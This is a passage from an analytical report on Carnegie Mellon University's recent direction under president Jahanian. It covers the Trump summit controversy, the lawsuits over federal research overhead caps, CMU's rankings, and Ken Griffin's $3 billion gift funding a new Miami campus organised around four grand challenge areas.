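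Jahanian gave two main reasons for hosting the summit. In the letter announcing it, published by Carnegie Mellon University, he wrote that CMU had a history of working with administrations of both parties and wanted its contributions to the nation to be "front and center". Kamala Harris had visited during her 2024 presidential campaign. In a second letter, which the university published on the eve of the event, he acknowledged the disagreement on campus and said universities should bring people together and let them express different views.

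The first reason is more convincing, because CMU depends on federal money and the summit put its researchers in front of cabinet members and the chief executives of about 50 companies. Strauss's objection applies to the second. The speakers came from both parties, but they largely agreed on building more data centres and power plants, and most of the disagreement took place outside the security fence.

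Jahanian's handling of the protests was mixed. CMU helped students hold a press conference and persuaded the Secret Service to leave the Fence, a campus landmark that students paint with messages, outside the security perimeter. On the morning of the summit, an anonymous message reading "No Rapists on Our Campus" appeared there. Jahanian had it painted over and closed the Fence to new messages until the following week. He said he objected to the message because it was an anonymous personal attack, not because of its viewpoint.

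He had also opposed the administration in court. In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, said it would add no more than 15% to a grant for overheads such as laboratories, computing and legal compliance. CMU joined the Association of American Universities' lawsuit that month as a plaintiff, alongside 12 other universities. Jahanian wrote in a letter published by the university that the cap would reduce CMU's rate by more than two-thirds, which means it was above 45%. Some estimates put the possible loss at more than $8 million.

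In May CMU joined a second lawsuit, over a similar cap at the NSF (Carnegie Mellon University, *CMU's Response to Federal F&A Cap for NSF*, 2025). TribLive reported that an appeals court ruled against the NIH cap in January 2026 and that the government let the deadline for appealing to the Supreme Court pass. The administration's attempts to cut overhead payments at the NSF and the energy and defence departments also failed.

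Between the two lawsuits, Jahanian signed a letter in which hundreds of college leaders opposed "unprecedented government overreach and political interference" and rejected "the coercive use of public research funding" (Finnegan, 2025, *Read the full letter from universities opposing 'government intrusion'*). Hosting Trump three months later was consistent with this, because the lawsuits and the summit both served to protect CMU's place in federally funded research. That shared purpose does not resolve McDonough's objection that hosting Trump lent the university's reputation to policies that were hurting people on its own campus.

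### What the rankings measure

CMU also uses rankings to support its claim to national leadership. By late 2026 its website listed it as 14th among national universities and first in nine undergraduate subjects, including AI, using categories from the media company U.S. News & World Report. U.S. News ranks undergraduate computing subjects by surveying deans and senior academics at other institutions, so first place in AI reflects CMU's reputation among people in the field. The ranking does not measure student learning or research quality.

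In November 2026 Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) came first in a new ranking, the AI-Ready Campus Index. CMU's *Inside CMU's Top-Ranked 'AI-Ready Campus'* (2026) describes the index as a benchmark of how institutions are preparing their entire campuses for a future driven by AI. This differs from leading the country in AI research, since a university could prepare its students and staff well without inventing anything. CMU's one-line summary of the result does not identify who compiled the index. This was the index's first edition, so there are no earlier results for comparison.

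## What do the $3 billion gift and the Miami campus change?

On 30 September 2026 Ken Griffin, the founder of the investment firm Citadel, committed $3 billion to Carnegie Mellon: $2 billion for a new campus in Miami and $1 billion for Pittsburgh. CMU Miami is to organise teaching and research around four large problems, whereas CMU AI linked existing departments. The new campus could be the biggest change in Jahanian's AI strategy, depending on who will hire the professors and award the degrees, which is still unclear. CMU's summaries of the gift mention no money reserved for AI safety or ethics.

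### The size of the gift

CMU says this is the largest single gift ever to a US university. Hollingsworth's Associated Press report, *Hedge fund CEO Ken Griffin gives record $3B to Carnegie Mellon*, compares it with the $2 billion that Nike co-founder Phil Knight and his wife Penny gave to Oregon Health & Science University in 2025 and the $1.8 billion that Michael Bloomberg gave to Johns Hopkins in 2018.

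CMU's recent seven-year fundraising campaign, Make Possible, raised more than $2.5 billion from over 72,000 donors, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Celebrating the Impact of Make Possible*. The goal had been $2 billion, and many people had doubted that CMU could reach it, as Aiken reported in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette when the campaign closed in 2025. Griffin has now committed more than all of those donors together. His gift is nearly as large as CMU's endowment, which the university valued at $3.5 billion in June 2025.

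The campaign money went to buildings, scholarships, professorships and research across the university. Griffin's gift is much more concentrated, with $2 billion for CMU Miami, $500 million for SCS and $500 million for what CMU calls the Pittsburgh campus's highest priorities. CMU does not appear to have published a payment schedule.

Griffin told an audience at CMU that posters of undergraduate research, which he called "world class work", first persuaded him to invest in the university (Franklin, 2026, *CMU got a record $3 billion donation toward a new campus*, Pittsburgh's Public Source). Griffin also owns a waterfront home in Miami, where the new campus will be.

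### Four problems instead of departments

CMU plans to start building on 35 acres in Wynwood, just north of downtown Miami, in 2027, subject to regulatory approval. The campus will eventually have 3,500 undergraduate and graduate students, according to *Carnegie Mellon campus comes to Miami* (Zavala, 2026), a report for the University of Miami's student newspaper. The area's three largest institutions already enrol about 135,000 students together, so CMU would add less than 3% to that total. Griffin's $2 billion is about $570,000 per student place, though much of it will presumably go on research.

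The campus website, published by Carnegie Mellon University, lists four grand challenge areas and suggests some research for each.

| Grand challenge area | Research it could include |
|---|---|
| Human health and biological discovery | Artificial organs, computer models of human biology, laboratories that run around the clock |
| National security and strategic capabilities | Military robots and autonomy, faster cyber defence, space |
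| Energy and climate resilience | Stronger power grids, better forecasts of extreme weather, restoring natural systems |
| Advanced manufacturing and industrial transformation | New materials, supply chains, factories where people work and learn alongside robots and AI |

Hollingsworth reported that the campus would focus on these areas rather than academic majors, but the website describes learning organised around societal challenges "rather than academic majors alone" and adds that "Disciplines still matter". Students might therefore still graduate in a subject such as computer science or biology after spending much of their time on a shared problem.

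The website presents advanced computing as something students and researchers will use in all four challenge areas, together with policy, design, the arts and the humanities. It does not list AI as an area of its own. This makes sense if AI is mainly a tool, as Jahanian usually describes it. It also means none of the four areas is specifically about making AI safe or studying its effects on society. The closest topics are in manufacturing, where CMU suggests research on new routes into careers as well as on factories.

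The contrast with CMU AI is clearest in *Higher Education Gets a New Model* (2026), where Carnegie Mellon University says it will not start with "conventional academic structures" and then create programmes to connect them. The approach it rejects is close to what Moore did in 2017, when he gave a common name and a shared framework to people who stayed in their own departments. CMU Miami has no departments yet, so nobody has to give up control of one.

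### How one challenge might work

Suppose researchers in the energy and climate area want to keep the power on in Miami during a hurricane. This problem combines topics on CMU's list, and the university wants to use the city as a "living laboratory".

Atmospheric scientists and machine learning researchers would start by forecasting wind and flooding street by street. Electrical engineers would use the forecast to predict which lines and substations might fail, and civil engineers would determine which of them could be raised or protected in time. The utility would have to share data about its equipment. Economists and policy researchers would estimate what each repair was worth and help decide who should get power back first. That decision is partly ethical, because the cheapest neighbourhood to reconnect may not be the one with the most people who depend on medical equipment.

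CMU already has people who could help design this. The 18 deans and faculty members it lists as contributors to CMU Miami include Costa Samaras, a civil engineer who helped lead the 2025 papers on energy and AI; Neil Donahue, an atmospheric chemist; and Vivian Loftness, an architecture professor. They all belong to departments in Pittsburgh, but CMU does not appear to have said how many of the Miami faculty will too.

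University departments normally decide whom to hire and have a large say in who gets a permanent post. If Pittsburgh's departments make those decisions for Miami, a machine learning researcher will have good reason to write papers that impress other machine learning researchers, even if the hurricane project needs something else. CMU Miami would then be closer to a well-funded version of CMU AI. If the challenge areas do their own hiring, CMU Miami would be a real departure from that model, but chemists and economists may have to judge the quality of a computer scientist's work.

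Teaching is harder still, because a first-year student cannot contribute much to a hurricane forecast without calculus, physics, statistics and programming. The campus could teach these in ordinary courses before students join a project, or introduce each one when the project requires it. The second approach would show students why they need the mathematics, but it could leave gaps. A student who learns only the statistics used in weather forecasting may struggle when they move to medical research.

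Jahanian has argued for teaching the foundations of a discipline, which suggests that CMU should be careful in designing the curriculum. A sensible curriculum would probably combine these foundations with project work, and could look more conventional than the publicity implies.

Several practical matters remain open in CMU's public outline:

- the names of the degrees and the courses everyone must take
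- tuition and financial aid
- how students will move between challenge areas
- what happens to an area's staff if CMU later replaces it with another

The last of these is a real possibility, since Jahanian calls the four areas "initial". A chemistry department will probably still exist in 50 years, but a group set up to solve a particular problem may close because it succeeds, fails or loses its funding.

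International students could be excluded from part of the work in national security, one of the four areas, because some defence research is secret or restricted by nationality. The Army programme that CMU has led since 2019 avoided much of this problem by funding fundamental research that universities could publish. CMU would need to decide whether to follow the same rule in Miami.

### Why Jahanian says AI requires a new model

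Jahanian gave AI as his reason for the change. According to Hollingsworth, he called AI one of the defining intellectual developments of our time and said universities would have to change their teaching, their research and their work with outside partners. On the campus website, Jahanian also describes an institution "grounded in human judgment".

There is a good case for the first part of this. Haas told him that AI at Arm was doing more of the specialised work that graduates used to start with. If AI can do that work, students may benefit from learning to choose problems and check results. Research is changing too, because an automated laboratory needs biologists, roboticists and machine learning specialists to work on the same equipment. A grand challenge area could bring them together permanently.

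It is less clear that AI requires a new campus, let alone one in Miami. CMU could have tried the model in Pittsburgh with a few hundred students and compared them with students in ordinary degrees. A new campus avoids years of negotiation with existing departments, and Miami offers new students and business partners. But the more immediate explanation is that Griffin, who lives there, offered $2 billion. He said the campus would place "our city at the heart of humanistic and scientific advancement".

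CMU had some presence in Florida before the gift. Hollingsworth reported that its computer science department runs an AI programme for middle school students there and in other states. The university is also working with the Gates Foundation to bring AI-powered materials to introductory mathematics classes at Miami Dade College. Those projects could reach many people who will never get into CMU, so they are closer than a selective campus to the broad access Jahanian has called for.

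### What the Pittsburgh money will pay for

CMU has described the purpose of the SCS money only in broad terms that could cover almost anything the school does. Carnegie Mellon University's *$500M Gift Will Fuel Next Era of Computer Science at Carnegie Mellon* (2026) says the gift will turn the school into a "global powerhouse" whose students, research and technologies address emerging global challenges.

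Jahanian sent an update on 22 October that, according to Carnegie Mellon's summary, covered some details of the $1 billion for Pittsburgh, the leadership of CMU Miami and plans for the four challenge areas. He called the gift "a defining moment for CMU". On 11 November he named the members of four faculty working groups, one for each area, which are to help shape the research agenda. So CMU chose the areas and announced the campus before it had settled what researchers there would do.

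None of these summaries mentions money for AI safety, ethics or social effects. SCS may still fund work on those subjects, since it already employs people who do it and could support them from the $500 million it is about to receive. The founding gifts for the K&L Gates endowment and the Block Center totaled $25 million, which the school could match by setting aside 5% of the new money.

The planners of CMU Miami include Illah Nourbakhsh, a roboticist who has written about the ethics of technology, and Vincent Conitzer, who studies how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. Their involvement makes ethical questions more likely to come up, but it doesn't guarantee a budget.

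The school could use the money. TribLive reported that it laid off 18 employees in August 2025 and told others to expect reassignment. A CMU spokesperson told TribLive that the decisions reflected a "routine and localized process" of reviewing budgets and staff. But Hebert's email about the changes referred faculty to a letter in which Jahanian had described significant financial pressures on higher education. CMU does not appear to have said whether the gift will restore any of the lost jobs.

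The $1 billion would also reduce CMU's dependence on federal agencies somewhat. If the university invested all of it and spent 4.5% a year, a typical rate for an endowment, it would have $45 million annually, enough to replace roughly a tenth of its federal research funding. If CMU spends the money on buildings instead, it will have less protection against federal cuts and higher maintenance costs.

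### The donor, the name and the city

Griffin is a major donor to the Republican Party, and The EDU Ledger's *A Record $3 Billion Gift Reshapes Carnegie Mellon’s Future* (2026) reported that CMU was facing scrutiny over his political ties. He is also joining the board of trustees. Although one trustee cannot set university policy alone, officials will find it harder to disagree with someone who has paid for an entire campus. Other donors already sit on the board, including Keith Block and Tod Johnson, but neither of them gave close to $3 billion.

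CMU's best answer to the concern about Griffin's influence is that professors helped develop the Miami plan and the working groups will help decide what to study. This is limited reassurance, because the groups are working within four areas that CMU and Griffin had already announced. Publishing the gift agreement would be more useful, since it would show whether Griffin has any say over appointments or research.

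The school's new name, the Kenneth C. Griffin School of Computer Science, has a precedent at Harvard. Griffin gave $300 million to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences in 2023, and the university renamed its graduate school after him, only the fourth time it had renamed a school after a donation. Hamid and Schisgall, in *Harvard Affiliates Slam Ken Griffin Donation, Citing Support for DeSantis*, reported objections to the gift over his support for Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor. Hamid, Herszenhorn and colleagues (2023), in *What’s in a Name?*, reported that many people were asking how Harvard sells naming rights and what it charges.

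Since 2016, CMU has had a formal *Naming Gifts Policy*, for which the vice president for university advancement, who runs fundraising, is responsible. Donors' names are common at CMU, and its business school is named after the hedge fund manager David Tepper. The School of Computer Science was an exception, having built its reputation over almost four decades without a donor's name.

For Pittsburgh, the obvious complaint is that $2 billion is going to another city. CMU said in its announcement that the gift will also "further elevate CMU in Pittsburgh" (Carnegie Mellon University, 2026). The remaining third of the record gift is still $1 billion, and there is no evidence that Griffin would have given the rest to Pittsburgh. However, the money is for the university, which had promised the city $3 million three months earlier.

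The longer-term risk to Pittsburgh is that new companies will start elsewhere. *Carnegie Mellon expands to Miami to test its university spinout model* (Crow, 2026) described the campus as a way to link Pittsburgh's research with entrepreneurs in Wynwood. Spinouts, which are companies that turn university research into products, often stay near their first investors and staff. Miami could help CMU create more of them overall, but Pittsburgh would lose companies if founders who would have stayed there moved to Florida.
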